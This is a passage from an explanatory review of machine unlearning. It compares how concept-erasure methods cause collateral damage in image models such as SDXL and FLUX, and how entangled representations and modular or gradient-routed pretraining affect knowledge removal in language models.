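
On SDXL, a newer image model that also uses cross-attention, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD and three targets:

| Target | κ in SDXL | Erased | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |

Dogs again had the highest coefficient, and their neighbouring categories had the greatest loss, even though ESD erased dogs least completely. Three targets are too few to show a reliable trend. The castle's coefficient was far higher than its 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, so a measurement on one model is a poor guide to another.

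FLUX processes text and image together and has no matching cross-attention layer, so the researchers used a substitute for κ. It was near 1 for every target, and also for aeroplanes and teapots, so it couldn't distinguish related from unrelated concepts. ESD still reduced the neighbour scores for dogs, cats and castles to between 35.6 and 40.5, while unrelated objects kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The researchers had adapted ESD to each model, so different settings may partly explain the larger loss on FLUX.

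### A controlled test in language models

The image experiments compare different concepts, and dogs differ from castles in many ways besides overlap. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) also compared different material, and found that unlearning gets harder when the material to forget is more entangled with the material to keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the material the same and changed the model.

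Researchers trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees. In every layer they reserved a few weights for biology. Biology articles could change only those weights, and for a tenth of the other articles the model ran without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. These rules applied for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model. Three measures of the final activations showed that biology became more separate as this share grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

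Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove biology from all six models with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text less probable while continuing to train on other text. RMU, also used in the language-model experiments, scrambles the activations that biology text produces. Weight divergence regularisation trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about a third. The table compares the damage in the most separated models with that in the ordinary one.

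| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |

RMU did very little damage to begin with, so its fourfold improvement is small in absolute terms. Still, this is the best evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

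The researchers acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. It likely also changed where the knowledge is stored. The training rules were designed to concentrate biology in a few weights, which might make it easier to remove even if its activations overlapped with those of other subjects as much as before. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. It also concerns a whole academic subject in small models, and dogs may be much harder to separate from other animals than biology is from history.

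### Building the separation in during training

The training rules come from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which used them to remove knowledge from a model by setting the reserved weights to zero after training. On Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than leaving the biology articles out of training, for the same performance on other subjects. It also preserved closely related subjects better for the same amount of forgetting. The method needed 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

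The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to get back to its normal level, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each restricted topic its own small module that they can switch off separately. They tested this on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, with topics such as virology and cybersecurity. Switching off a module had almost the same effect as training a separate model without that topic, and the gap between the full model and the restricted one grew with model size.

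These methods reduce the trade-off without contradicting the bound, because they produce a model with less overlap. They can't remove the overlap that comes from the subject itself. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues used children's stories on 48 themes and scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the stories equally well. On stories about deadlines, a model with the module for that theme switched off scored 0.61, and a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Both models had learned much of what they needed from stories on the other themes.

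The same effect would probably be stronger for dogs. A model that keeps all its information about wolves, foxes and pets also keeps most of the information needed to predict text about dogs. Making those predictions any worse would mean removing some of the information about the other animals.

The separation also has to be planned before training, so it doesn't help with an existing model. Somebody also has to label the text, though Shilov and colleagues found that their method tolerates missing labels fairly well. When they left some of the Spanish stories in a bilingual dataset unlabelled, training on those stories still mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. But these were whole stories in another language, and a dog often appears in a single sentence of a text about something else. Nobody has tested whether training on that sentence would mostly change the weights reserved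 for dogs.
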